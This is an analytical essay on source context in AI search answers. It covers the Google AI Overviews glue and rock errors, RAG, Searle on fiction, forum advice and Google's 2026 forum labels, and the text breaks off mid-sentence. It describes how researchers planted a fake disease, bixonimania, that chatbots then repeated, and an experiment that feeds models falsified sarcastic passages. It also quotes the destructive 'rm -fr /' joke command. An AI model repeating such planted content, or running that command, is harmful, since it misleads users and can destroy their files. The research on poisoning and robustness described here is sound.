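# Should language models preserve and signal the source context of the advice they retrieve?

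## What source context is, and how a joke became a recipe

AI Overviews are short answers that Google places above the ordinary list of links on a search page. A language model writes them from web pages that Google's search system finds for the query. Google opened the feature to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and two years later the company said it had more than 2.5 billion users, Fortune (2026) reported. Within weeks of the launch, people were sharing answers in which the model had turned jokes into advice. The two best known recommended adding glue to pizza sauce and eating a small rock every day. They are still the standard examples, and *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites them first when it discusses the faults of AI search.

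The model invented very little in either case. Each answer followed a real page fairly closely but left out the facts that the page's first readers had used to decide how to take it. Any advice from the web, including sensible advice, raises the questions of whether an assistant should keep such facts and whether it should pass them on.

### The glue and the rocks

Someone asked Google how to keep cheese from sliding off a pizza. According to 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users*, the reply included a suggestion to add "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to the sauce for tackiness. The suggestion came from an 11-year-old comment on Reddit, a discussion forum site that Google pays about $60 million a year under a data-sharing agreement. 80 Level reprinted the comment, which had eight upvotes. Its writer recommended an eighth of a cup of Elmer's glue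 and said it would stop the sliding and add "a little unique flavor".

The overview kept the quantity, the tackiness and the word "non-toxic". It dropped the flavour, which gives the joke away, and the "I recommend" that marked the tip as one person's opinion. It also left out the rest of the thread. Futurism's *In Deep Dish* pointed out that the top comment gave the right diagnosis ("Too much sauce, bro"), so a visitor to the page would have seen a sound answer along with the joke.

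The advice to eat rocks came less directly, through a reprint. In 2021 The Onion, an American satirical newspaper, published an article in which geologists at UC Berkeley urge Americans to eat at least one small rock a day. ResFrac, a firm that sells geological software, reprinted the beginning on its own site because the photograph showed a geophysicist who advises the company. The reprint, *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), quotes a "Dr. Joseph Granger" on the merits of gravel, suggests hiding loose rocks in peanut butter, and ends with people in hospital after trying to eat boulders. Its text does not name The Onion, although a link led to the full article. The firm added a note thanking The Onion and welcoming "our AI visitors" only in May 2024.

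The technology blogger John Gruber (2024) preserved Google's answer, which began with "According to UC Berkeley geologists", cited minerals and vitamins, and then added that some people advise against eating pebbles because they can get stuck in the large intestine. The source it named exists only in the joke. The answer also hedged, but it presented a comedian's line and a medical fact as two schools of thought.

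*AI Overviews*, Google's blog post on the affair, mostly blamed the source material. Google said it had built the feature to show only information backed up by top web results, so the feature seldom "hallucinates", or makes things up. Google attributed most errors to misread questions, misread nuances of language or a shortage of good pages. Practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and hardly anyone had written seriously about it, a gap Google calls a "data void". The overview therefore "faithfully linked" to one of the only sites that addressed the question. Google attributed the glue advice to sarcastic or "troll-y" forum posts.

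Google also complained of faked screenshots, and reported that overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries. That figure counts harmful or obscene material, so it doesn't measure how often an overview treated a joke as serious.

Google made more than a dozen changes. It got better at detecting nonsensical questions, included less satire and humour, limited user-generated content where it could mislead, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query. Most of these changes exclude material, which is a reasonable first response but obviously loses some useful advice too. In its post, Google praises forums as a source of authentic first-hand information, and a filter that removes the glue comment because it came from Reddit also removes the comment about "too much sauce".

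Exclusion by type of site also misses some cases altogether. In June 2024 Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, passed on a report from The Verge that a question about how much glue to put on pizza still brought the same advice, now with a citation to a Business Insider article about the fiasco. Business Insider is neither a satirical paper nor a forum. (When Fortune's reporters tried similar searches, they got no overview at all.)

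### How such a system writes an answer

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text so far, and repeating this until the answer is complete. Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters, a huge set of numbers. These parameters store a great deal of knowledge about the world, including that glue is not food, but they don't include a list of the pages each fact came from.

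Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds a search to this. The system searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Their retriever turned the question and every chunk into lists of numbers and selected the few chunks whose numbers best matched the question's. The system then joined each of these chunks to the question, and the model wrote its answer from the combined text. On one set of questions, the model was right 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved chunk contained the answer, so it was also using its own knowledge. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists a third component, alongside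 retrieval and generation, that combines outside knowledge with the model's own. If the search retrieves a joke, this component should keep the model from treating it as serious advice.

Wikipedia was an easy case because all of its articles are serious and written for a general reader, so a system loses little by treating every chunk as the same kind of text. On the open web, the next chunk may come from a clinical guideline, a sales page or a short story, and 100 words from the middle of any of them can look much alike.

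### Provenance, source context and context collapse

The provenance of a text is its author, its publisher, and its date and place of publication. Its source context is the set of facts about its origin that change how a reader should take it: whether the writer meant it seriously, for whom, and under what conditions it holds. A drug dose in a hospital protocol may be correct for a patient monitored by nurses and dangerous for someone alone at home. The need for monitoring is part of the dose's source context, even if the sentence that gives the dose omits it.

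Provenance is often the best clue to source context, but people can have either one without the other. Someone who knows only that the rock article is on a geological software firm's site has its provenance but not its context and, if anything, has a reason to take it more seriously. Someone told only "that was a joke" has the context without needing to know the author or date. The Business Insider citation is a clearer example of provenance without context. The publisher was a real news organisation and the link was accurate, but the article gave the sentence about glue as an example of a blunder.

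For the way such facts get lost there is a term from the study of social media. Marwick and boyd (2010), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, asked Twitter users whom they imagined reading their posts, and got 226 responses from 181 people. Some pictured friends, some fans, some only themselves. Twitter, the two researchers argued, flattens all these audiences into one, and they used the name "context collapse" for this. They borrowed an older illustration from the media scholar Joshua Meyrowitz: the Black Power advocate Stokely Carmichael had one style for black audiences and another for white ones, and on television he had to choose. He chose the first and alienated white viewers. (Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, use the same phrase for something unrelated, the loss of detail when an AI agent keeps rewriting its own notes.)

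Marwick and boyd were mainly interested in the speaker's difficulty in presenting oneself to everybody at once. With retrieved advice, most of the difficulty falls on the reader. They touch on this when they note that people who repost a message often alter it, and that it may then lose any reference to the original. A RAG system routinely does the same. It arguably removes more context, since a stranger who finds a reposted joke on Twitter can usually see an account name and look at that account's other posts, whereas the pizza cook saw a recommendation at the top of a Google page, in the same style as every other answer there.

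### Preserving and signalling

Whether language models should preserve source context and whether they should signal it are separate questions. Preserving it means keeping the facts about a text's origin available to the model from the page to the answer, and letting them affect what the model concludes. Signaling it means telling the user those facts.

Preserving source context is partly up to whoever builds the search system. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) states that a model acts only on what is in its limited input window. The model's parameters matter too, but they cannot reveal which site a chunk retrieved this morning came from. If the software passes the model 100 words on pebbles and digestive health without the publisher's name, the model can only guess the source from the style. Even when the name is in the window, the model may ignore it.

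A model can preserve source context without signaling it to the user. Suppose it receives the rock article with The Onion's name attached, gives the article no weight, and replies that people should not eat rocks. The user gets a correct answer and seems to lose nothing by never hearing of The Onion.

A system can also signal source context without preserving it in the advice. Software can attach a label such as "from a discussion forum" to an answer after the model has written it; Google introduced its own forum labels in 2026. If the labelled answer still recommends glue in the style of a cookbook, the source's context had no influence on the advice, and the user must discount the advice without help. A bare link, like the one to the software firm, gives the user even less, because it shows only where the advice came from and the user must work out the context.

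The second of these two failures seems worse, at least when the model could have settled the matter itself. The case for signalling is stronger when it couldn't, either because the advice holds only under conditions that only the user can check, or because the source is moderately reliable and the user might reasonably trust it more or less than the model does.

### What a source is worth as evidence

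Why should the source change the conclusion at all, if the words are the same? Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. Let X be some claim, and write the confidence in X as odds, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. Then, after reading a text that says X,

posterior odds = prior odds × P(text says X if X is true) / P(text says X if X is false).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely this kind of source is to say X if X is true than if it is false. The wording of the claim is the same in the numerator and the denominator, so good and bad sources differ only in the two probabilities.

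Suppose a household tip starts at odds of 1 to 4 of being true (the numbers here are invented for illustration). A reference work prints most true tips of this kind and very few false ones, a forum prints a fair number of both, and a satirist picks lines regardless of whether they are true.

| Source of the tip | P(says X if true) | P(says X if false) | Ratio | Posterior odds | Probability of X |
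|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference work | 0.60 | 0.01 | 60 | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| Forum post | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Satirical article | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The satirical article does not change the odds that its advice is good. Its likelihood ratio is arguably a little below 1, since a joke about eating rocks works only because rocks are bad food, so reading the article should make a person slightly less inclined to believe the advice.

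Now suppose the system has discarded the source, and the text could equally well have come from any of the three. The best available ratio is then the average of the first column divided by the average of the second, about 7, which gives a probability of 64% whichever source the text came from. That is far too low for the reference work and far too high for the other two. The system can't correct this when it answers unless the style of the passage reveals its origin.

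In the formula, "text says X" has to mean that the text asserts X. The Business Insider article contained the advice about glue but did not assert it, so a system that only checks for the words enters the wrong evidence. Ratios can be multiplied only when the sources are independent, so the software firm's reprint adds no evidence to The Onion's original, however many sites carry the piece.

The calculation also shows that the rocks example is a weaker argument for source context than its fame suggests. If the prior odds that people should eat a daily rock are one to a million, even a reference work, with its ratio of 60, would raise them only to 60 to a million. A model that used its general knowledge would therefore have rejected the advice from any source. A less famous answer from the same weeks is a better test. The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers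 from The Onion* reported that a search for the colour of the CIA's highlighters returned "black", which was an Onion joke from 2005. Few people have a firm prior belief about the colour of the CIA's highlighters, and black is odd but possible. Only knowing that the answer came from The Onion could have exposed the mistake, because neither the model's general knowledge nor the user's would catch it.

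## Satire and fiction: text that was never meant as advice

The Onion's writers made no claim about the colour of the CIA's highlighters, so they were neither mistaken nor lying. When an ordinary web page contains a false claim, someone was wrong or dishonest, and readers can object that the author should have checked. A reader who made the same objection to The Onion would be mistaking a joke for a factual claim. So before an assistant assesses how reliable the author of such a line is, it has to determine whether the author meant the line as a claim.

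### Pretending to assert

The best-known account of the difference is the philosopher John Searle's *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975). It compares a New York Times report by Eileen Shanahan with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a young lieutenant potters about a garden near Dublin in April 1916. Almost every word in both has its ordinary, literal meaning. But Shanahan is asserting something, and Searle holds that a speaker who does so must commit herself to its truth, believe it, be able to offer evidence or reasons for it, and not be saying what is already obvious to everyone. Readers can call Shanahan wrong, careless or a liar if she breaks one of these rules, but they can't fault Murdoch for having no evidence that the lieutenant existed.

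In Searle's view, Murdoch is pretending to make assertions. Someone who pretends to be President Nixon to get past the Secret Service intends to deceive, but someone who does so in a game of charades does not, because the other players know it is a game. Novelists pretend in this second sense. Author and reader share conventions that suspend the usual commitments of a statement without changing what its words mean. Searle remarks that someone who had never learned these conventions would mistake fiction for lying.

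A model that receives a paragraph with no source attached is in a similar position. It may have learned the conventions and still be unable to tell whether they apply. Searle argues that the author's intention makes a text fiction, not any property of its grammar or meaning. If he is right, no classifier could establish from the words alone whether a text is fiction. Most humorists want people to get the joke, so they leave hints, and a classifier can do well by using them. But hints are only evidence of an intention, and a deadpan writer may leave very few.

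Some philosophers think Searle is wrong about pretence and that telling a story is a speech act in its own right, like asking or promising. Searle objects that every sentence would then need one meaning in novels and another in newspapers, and people would have to learn both. This dispute doesn't matter for retrieval, since neither side thinks the novelist vouches for her sentences. It matters more that some fiction spreads falsehoods about the real world, occasionally on purpose. *Fictions that don't tell the truth* examines such cases and concludes that fictional statements can be misleading but are never lies.

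Sarcasm should be treated separately from satire and fiction because it makes an assertion. Searle distinguishes "nonserious" speech, such as "Once upon a time there lived a wise king", from speech that is serious but not literal, such as "Hegel is a dead horse on the philosophical market". He doesn't discuss sarcasm there, but it seems to belong in the second category. A forum user who writes "sure, pour water on burning oil, great idea" is asserting roughly the opposite of the words. A satirical article barely changes the odds that a claim is true, as the likelihood ratios in the previous section showed. A sarcastic comment from someone who knows about oil fires should lower those odds, so a filter that removes both as "humour" loses a useful warning.

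### Using a sentence and mentioning it

A serious author may also write a sentence without asserting it. Philosophers distinguish between using an expression and mentioning it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to talk about a man, while "'Jim' has three letters" mentions it to talk about a word. The same distinction applies to whole sentences. A cook who tells a friend "Put glue in the sauce" uses the sentence. Business Insider's article about Google's blunder mentioned it. The AI Overview that later gave the glue advice, citing that article, turned the mention back into a use.

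Quotation marks convey much of this distinction in writing, but they are easy to lose, for example when a passage boundary falls in the middle of a long quotation. Speech has no obvious equivalent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so a voice assistant may drop the marks even when the written answer had them. Even intact quotation marks don't settle everything, because reporters often use and mention the same words at once. When a newspaper writes that an appeals court said a law's wording "makes no sense", the reporter is passing on both the court's opinion and its phrase, without necessarily sharing the opinion.

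Pages that debunk myths mention them often, so a search system that matches questions to passages by wording will tend to find a myth in the articles that refute it.

### Which cues survive when someone lifts a sentence out

People who read The Onion on its own site rarely need to think about whether a sentence is meant seriously. They rely on cues, most of which come from the surrounding page rather than the sentence itself.

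| Cue | What a visitor to the page sees | What remains in a short passage |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The Onion's name and logo | Nothing, unless the software attaches the name |
| Section label | "Humour", "Fiction", "Short stories" | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Date | 1 April | Usually nothing |
| Surroundings | Other joke headlines, replies under a forum comment | Usually nothing |
| Genre conventions | A wise king, a narrator, a deadpan expert | The style, which may point the wrong way |
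| Absurdity | A claim that cannot be right | The claim, if the passage happens to include it |

Satirical news is especially hard to recognize by genre because it works by sounding like real news, whereas a fairy tale is recognizable even in fragments. The geologists who recommend eating rocks have titles and a university, so a model that looks for signs of credibility will find them.

Absurdity is the sign of satire or fiction most likely to survive when a text loses its source context, but it is less reliable than it seems. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* describes a Cambridge Festival event where four people presented research and the audience voted on who was lying. The two honest researchers received the most votes. One was an astrophysicist in galactic archaeology, the study of the Milky Way's history through the chemistry of old stars. Someone in the audience thought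 the field had "too cool a name to exist". The two liars, an actor posing as a climate researcher and a real researcher presenting falsified results, received the fewest votes. One game with a single audience can't establish a general error rate, but many true things sound invented, and a model that discarded whatever sounded odd would lose some of them too.

### Bixonimania

The fullest test of these cues outside a laboratory began in early 2024. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, taught health professions students how language models get their data. She explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted a case she could follow from a loose mention on the web to a chatbot's diagnosis. She and her team invented bixonimania, a condition that turns the eyelids pink after too much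 blue light from screens. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) about it. She gave the lead author a university affiliation because universities rank highly as sources. She consulted physicians and patients beforehand to limit the risk of harm.

The team left clues it thought no human reader could miss. The lead author is called Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, which translates as "lying loser", and neither his university nor its city exists. At least one of the papers contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

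The position of the clues matters a great deal, however. Long stretches of the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), resemble any minor dermatology paper. Its abstract presents a randomised trial in which four weeks of daily blue light darkened the skin around people's eyes, gives p-values, and ends with a call for further research. The word "made-up" first appears in the study design, where the researchers recruit "fifty made-up individuals", and it appears only twice more. The Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, with its "work in advanced trickery", appears near the end, under funding. The introduction and discussion, which are the parts most likely to match a question about why someone's eyelids are pink, contain none of these clues.

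The abstract has two mistakes that a specialist would catch but a layperson would probably miss. It places blue light at 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red, and it refers to skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I to VI. The reference list also gives the term a false history. It includes a 2023 article on "Bixonimania Management", from before anyone had published the word.

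In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania, a disease invented by researchers, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and OpenAI's ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Nature reported the experiment two years later, and Smithsonian magazine took these answers from that report. Tangermann added in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the AI search engine Perplexity also accepted the disease as real.

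Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mostly to training data, particularly Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The dates suggest that live search contributed more. The earliest answers appeared in April, when the first blog post was only weeks old, and developers normally stop collecting training data months before they release a model. Those answers also cannot have come from the trial, because its preprint went up on 6 May.

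The wording of the questions also matters. Some included the disease's name, which can lead the chatbot to assume the disease is real. Others were only about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms without the name, the chatbot first raised conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled those out, it asked about screen time, and it brought up bixonimania only after she confirmed that she spent a lot of time in front of a screen. An ordinary user with sore eyes would mostly have heard sensible suggestions, so the result is less alarming than the headlines, but it is still a concern for anyone who kept asking.

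Three dermatologists then repeated the claim in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. Their November 2024 paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), reported on 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in India. In the discussion, between remarks on screen time and eye rubbing, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited a source for it.

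That sentence is an assertion in Searle's full sense because its authors vouched for its truth, though they were wrong. A filter that recognised every joke on the web would have blocked the preprints but let this paper through, because it contains no jokes. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more confident that the disease was real, which is plausible, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the preprints.

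Cureus did not retract the paper until 30 March 2026, after an enquiry from Nature, citing "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". The preprint server withdrew the trial by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) on 10 April, for "fabricated and non-authentic content". For most of March, a chatbot that searched for the disease could find a peer-reviewed article that presented it as real, and no retraction or withdrawal notice.

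That month, Nature asked about bixonimania on ChatGPT, which answered that it "is probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later, Tangermann reports, ChatGPT said that the disease was real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at providing safe and accurate medical information. Two answers can't confirm or refute that, though they do show that ChatGPT can be right once and wrong a few days later. Chatbots choose their words partly at random and may search the web on one occasion and not on the next, so it would take many runs to find out how often ChatGPT got it right.

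Bixonimania was fiction to readers who reached the acknowledgements and could recognize the pretense, but it was effectively a lie to any person or program that stopped at the abstract. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of any satire that is read in excerpts. A professional style probably makes the problem worse. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* quotes a researcher named Omar, who told Nature that hallucination rates rise when a text looks like a doctor's writing.

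### Experiments with sarcastic passages

The bixonimania case covers only one disease and a handful of conversations. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional RAG LLMs*, ran a controlled experiment on a related problem. They took questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set whose answers are in Wikipedia, and retrieved passages for each one. Language models then rewrote the passages in a sarcastic tone. One version kept the facts correct, while for the other a model first falsified the facts, including the one that answered the question, and then added the sarcasm. The model being tested was given ten passages and asked to answer the question.

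The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the last two columns, the researchers placed false sarcastic passages next to correct ones. For the final column, they also told the model to consider what each passage was meant to convey, and tagged every passage as sarcastic or not.

| Model | Original passages | Sarcastic but true | False sarcastic passages added | The same, with instruction and tags |
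|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 45.6 | 45.4 | 41.4 | 48.2 |
| Llama2-70B | 50.9 | 48.9 | 45.0 | 42.7 |
| Mistral-8B | 46.3 | 46.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 46.4 | 47.0 | 43.9 | 44.4 |

Tone alone had little effect on scores. Three of the four models scored within a point of their original result, and the fourth lost two points. False sarcastic passages lowered scores by 2.5 to 5.9 points, so the models could interpret sarcasm but didn't discount passages because of it.

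The tags helped less than one might hope. The smallest Llama model gained almost seven points, but it also gained 3.4 on the original passages, which contained no sarcasm, so perhaps half of the benefit came from the new instructions. The Mistral models gained about half a point. The paper's text reports a 3.9% improvement for Llama2-70B, but its own table shows that model doing worse with the tags on every version of the test. The models mostly failed to use even correct tags, so better sarcasm detection would not have helped much. Tags from an automatic detector gave nearly the same scores as tags that the researchers knew to be right.

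Reichman and colleagues also tried the opposite approach and trained a model to rewrite every passage in a neutral tone. When false passages were present, this raised both Llama models' scores by about two to four points and barely changed Mistral's. The method has some merit for improving scores on Wikipedia questions, but it looks like a mistake for satire because it removes the last hint that the author was joking and leaves the answering model with a plain false statement. The test was unlikely to reveal this problem because the correct passage usually sat next to the false one, whereas a data void has no correct passage.

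All four models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The passages are also Wikipedia articles restyled as sarcasm, not the work of real satirists. Their most useful lesson is that a reader can't tell from a sarcastic tone whether the facts in a text are meant to be true, because in the sarcastic-but-true version the right policy was to believe the passage.

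### Hard cases

Suppose someone asks how to make a sailing boat lie quietly in a storm, and the search returns a page from a sea novel in which the captain backs the main topsail. The technique is real, but is the novel evidence for it? Under Searle's test, an author is committed to a claim if readers would count an error in it as the author's mistake. Conan Doyle made a mistake if Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson walk from Baker Street to Paddington Station by an impossible route, but not if Watson never existed. By that test, a realistic sea novelist has some commitment to describing correctly how ships work.

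A novel is weak evidence about seamanship. The captain may be a fool whose orders the author made wrong on purpose, to sink the ship later in the story. A modern sloop also has no main topsail to back, so its crew would back the jib, the small sail at the front. *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) notes that people have argued for centuries over whether fiction educates or misleads, but that the idea of testing it is quite new, so nobody can reliably quantify how much weight such a passage deserves. The assistant does better to treat the novel as a lead, look the technique up in a seamanship manual and base its advice on that.

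A joke may contain a true tip. A humorous list of things to do when a pan of oil catches fire might include screaming, blaming your flatmate, turning off the heat and putting a lid on the pan. The last two are right. An assistant should recommend them because fire services do, and the list is no further evidence for them. The assistant loses very little by discarding the joke in this case, since good safety advice is rarely available only in jokes.

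A model that discards the Onion joke must not conclude that its claim is false, since the joke doesn't rule out that the CIA uses black highlighters. A model that has learned to distrust satire could easily overcorrect and call the claim a myth, which would also be an unsupported assertion.

Searle also points out that a work of fiction can contain genuine assertions. He takes the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, to be one. The label on the whole work is therefore a good default for each sentence, but it can be wrong for a few.

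Unlabelled parody is the worst case. On 1 April 2006 the BMJ, a leading medical journal, described "motivational deficiency disorder", a form of extreme laziness that could supposedly stop people from breathing. The publisher's name would have misled any system that relied on it, and the date was one of the few signs of parody outside the text. If Searle is right about intention, some parodies will fool every reader who has only the text.

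An assistant can still look for a second source that doesn't rely on the first. In the spring of 2024, every page on bixonimania led back to one team in Gothenburg, and a search for the lead author's university would have found nothing. This check can also cast doubt on a real disease that doctors have only just discovered, since that too starts with a single paper. An assistant should therefore treat a lone source of unknown seriousness with low confidence and say that it found no other. It should disregard the source entirely only if it has good reason to think the text was meant as a joke.

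### When to mention a discarded passage

Once a model has identified a passage as satire or fiction, it should usually disregard the passage and answer from the other information it has. Someone who asks why their eyelids are pink needs to hear about conjunctivitis and allergies. Mentioning a Swedish hoax would puzzle them, and they might later remember the name of the made-up disease and only vaguely recall that a chatbot had mentioned it.

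A model should explain the source when someone asks whether bixonimania is dangerous. They have seen the word somewhere, quite possibly in a chatbot's answer from 2024, and if the model says only that the disease doesn't exist, they will still wonder about the scientific papers that describe it. The model should add that researchers invented the disease as a test and that a journal retracted an article that had treated it as real. Someone who asks how many rocks to eat has most likely seen the joke too, and the model can explain in one clause that the idea came from The Onion.

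The question about the highlighters falls between these cases. The user hasn't mentioned The Onion and may never have read it, but no serious page gives a colour, and anyone who keeps searching will probably find the Onion article that does. The assistant should say that it has no reliable answer and that the answer "black" found online comes from a joke.

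## Advice from niche forums and expert-only settings

A photographer who writes on a forum that the northern lights need a 15-second exposure is giving sincere and correct advice, but assumes that every reader has a tripod. The other members probably find the advice useful because they use tripods and cameras with manual settings. Someone who tries it with a handheld phone will get a blurred photo.

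Professional manuals and clinical references also contain much advice that assumes the reader has certain equipment. Editors check a manual before it is published, and usually nobody checks a forum post, so an assistant has good reason to trust the manual more. But the manual's greater reliability doesn't help a reader who lacks the tripod or medical equipment that the advice requires.

### What forum members take for granted

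Advice on niche forums assumes that readers have similar equipment to the members, which is the easiest assumption to spot. It also assumes that they share the members' attitude to risk. On a forum for overclockers, who run their processors faster than the manufacturer allows, a setting that burns out one chip in fifty might pass for good advice because members have budgeted for a dead chip. The same setting would be too risky for a student who has an essay due and no money set aside to replace their only laptop.

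Some forum advice is a joke that only regulars understand. An old Linux joke tells beginners to speed up their computer by removing the French language pack with the command "rm -fr /". The command actually deletes everything it can reach, without asking for confirmation. Most current systems refuse to run it unless the user adds another option, partly because people kept running it. Regulars know the joke well, so they don't bother to label it.

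A forum thread is more like a conversation than an article, and its most useful post may be a late reply reporting that the fix in the second post wrecked someone's gearbox. Regular members know to read to the end, but a passage taken only from the second post omits that warning.

Writers sensibly leave out their assumptions, because a post that listed them all would bore its intended readers, and they would stop reading.

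### What forums know and what they get wrong

People with type 1 diabetes are one of the best examples of a community knowing something first. Around 2015, some of them worked out how to connect a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a small computer that kept adjusting the dose. They put the instructions online before any company sold a comparable system. A randomised trial in New Zealand, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2022, tested software that grew out of this work. After six months, its users spent about 14 percentage points more of the day in the target glucose range than people with an ordinary pump and sensor, a difference of over three hours.

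Early versions worked only with certain old pumps, whose radio link had a security flaw that let an outside computer send them commands. Each user also had to enter personal settings, because the same dose of insulin lowers one person's blood sugar much more than another's. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned against unauthorised combinations of such devices after one user received an insulin overdose and needed medical treatment.

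In 2015, a useful answer to a patient asking about such a system had to draw on forum posts while keeping track of which pump and which patient each post was about. An assistant that trusted only official pages would have said that no such system existed, and one that copied a number from a thread could have given the patient a stranger's insulin settings.

Programmers' forums have a similar record. In their 2017 paper *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Felix Fischer and colleagues searched 1.3 million Android apps for security-related code copied from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. About 15% of the apps contained such code, and nearly all of those contained at least one insecure snippet. Not all of the insecure code was bad advice where it first appeared. Some snippets switch off the check that a server is genuine, which a programmer may reasonably do while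 testing on a private machine but must undo before releasing the app. Many people evidently copied the code and released their apps without restoring the check.

These are well-studied communities, and neither case shows how often an ordinary forum tip is right. Probably no single figure could describe all forums, since a forum of aircraft mechanics has little in common with a forum of crypto investors. Discounting all forum advice equally would therefore be crude, and unfair to lay people who know their subject.

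Google's feature What People Suggest, launched on American phones in March 2025, used AI to collect patients' posts from sites such as Reddit, Quora and X, according to TechSpot. Google's example was a person with arthritis who wants to know how others with the condition exercise. Google later dropped the feature, and insists that safety and quality were not the reason. Critics had objected that the material came from forum conversations and not from medical professionals, according to eWEEK's *Google Kills AI Health Feature After Safety Backlash* (2026).

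That objection partly misses the point, because someone who asks how other patients exercise is asking for the views of non-professionals. A better objection is that "people with arthritis" covers both a 30-year-old with one sore knee and an 80-year-old with two artificial hips. A summary of what people suggest could easily give either of them a routine suited to the other.

### Google's labels of May 2026

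Google limited its use of forum posts after the glue affair, but in May 2026 it moved partway back toward using them. Budaraju (2026) announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, would include previews of public discussions and social media posts. Each link would carry more context, such as the creator's name, handle or community. In the announcement's example, a person researching how to photograph the northern lights might see quotes from a photography forum about exposure time, with a link to the full conversation.

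Google's sample image showed quotes from Reddit, other forums and WordPress blogs under the title "Expert Advice". Engadget's *Google's AI search results will now turn to Reddit for expert advice* first treated this as the section's name, then added Google's explanation that the title changes. MacRumors' *Google Search AI Mode Gets 'Expert Advice' From Reddit and Social Media* gives "Community Perspectives" as another title and says the choice depends on the query and the response.

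The glue tip is a fair test of whether these labels restore the source context. Under the new design, it might have appeared as a quotation, with a link to the thread and its writer's handle, Fucksmith. Most cooks would then have realized that the tip was not serious. The quotation would also have kept the words "I recommend," which the 2024 overview dropped.

Most handles are less helpful, because a name like "nightowl_77" is meaningful only to regulars who have read that member's posts for years. The name of the community is more useful because it hints at the intended audience. Advice from a forum for professional landscape photographers presumably assumes a better camera than advice from a forum for phone owners. But a handle and a community name are still mostly provenance. They don't include the tripod, the date or the later reply warning that 15 seconds is far too long for a bright,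 fast-moving display. The user can find these details by following the link, but may not do so.

The title "Expert Advice" implies that the writers are experts. MediaPost's *Google AI Search Scours Social For 'Experts'* complains that Google has not made clear how it decides who is an expert, beyond suggesting that a person who has visited a place or lived through an event may count as one. This standard is generous. It would make anyone who has had a kidney stone an expert on kidney stones, even though the experience qualifies them only to describe the pain, not to recommend treatment.

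Google also uses "expert advice" in its ordinary sense. In its description of AI Overviews, Google says that for many queries about health or money, they tell people when it's important to "seek out expert advice", which clearly means advice from a doctor or financial adviser. A person who takes that warning seriously could reasonably misread a box of Reddit quotes headed "expert advice".

"Community Perspectives" seems the right title for nearly every such box, and "Expert Advice" misstates the context unless someone has checked who the writers are. Many people on a northern lights forum are experts, but even there, the title "Expert Advice" has the drawback of encouraging beginners to copy their settings exactly.

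How much harm a wrong title does depends on the question. In *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*, a later announcement, Google promises a carousel of posts from forums and social media. Its example is a search about a sea lion, where a bad opinion would harm no one. But a title picked automatically for each query could also appear above posts about chest pain, and neither announcement rules this out.

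Fewer forum posts may now reach Google's AI answers. Schwartz (2026), in *Reddit Continues To Decline*, reports that by late November Reddit ranked for fewer and fewer queries in Google's ordinary results. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, notes from Google's documentation that the AI answers depend on the same ranking systems. Reddit's share of those answers has therefore probably fallen too, though the charts Schwartz reprints from Glenn Gabe don't measure it. Gabe found that Reddit's machine-translated pages had suffered badly. If those pages appear less often, there will be less context collapse, because translated threads reach readers in countries that the forum's members never had in mind.

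### Why credibility is the wrong measure

Expert-only advice is correct for trained people with the right equipment or supervision, and unsafe or misleading for others. A system that ranks sources by credibility will favour this advice, which is right if the aim is to find true text. But the system's answer tends to omit who the advice is for, while still relying on the source's reputation.

Suppose a hospital protocol gives a dose that is right for 99% of patients whom nurses monitor and for 5% of people at home. Write C for the condition that the person asking is a monitored patient. Then

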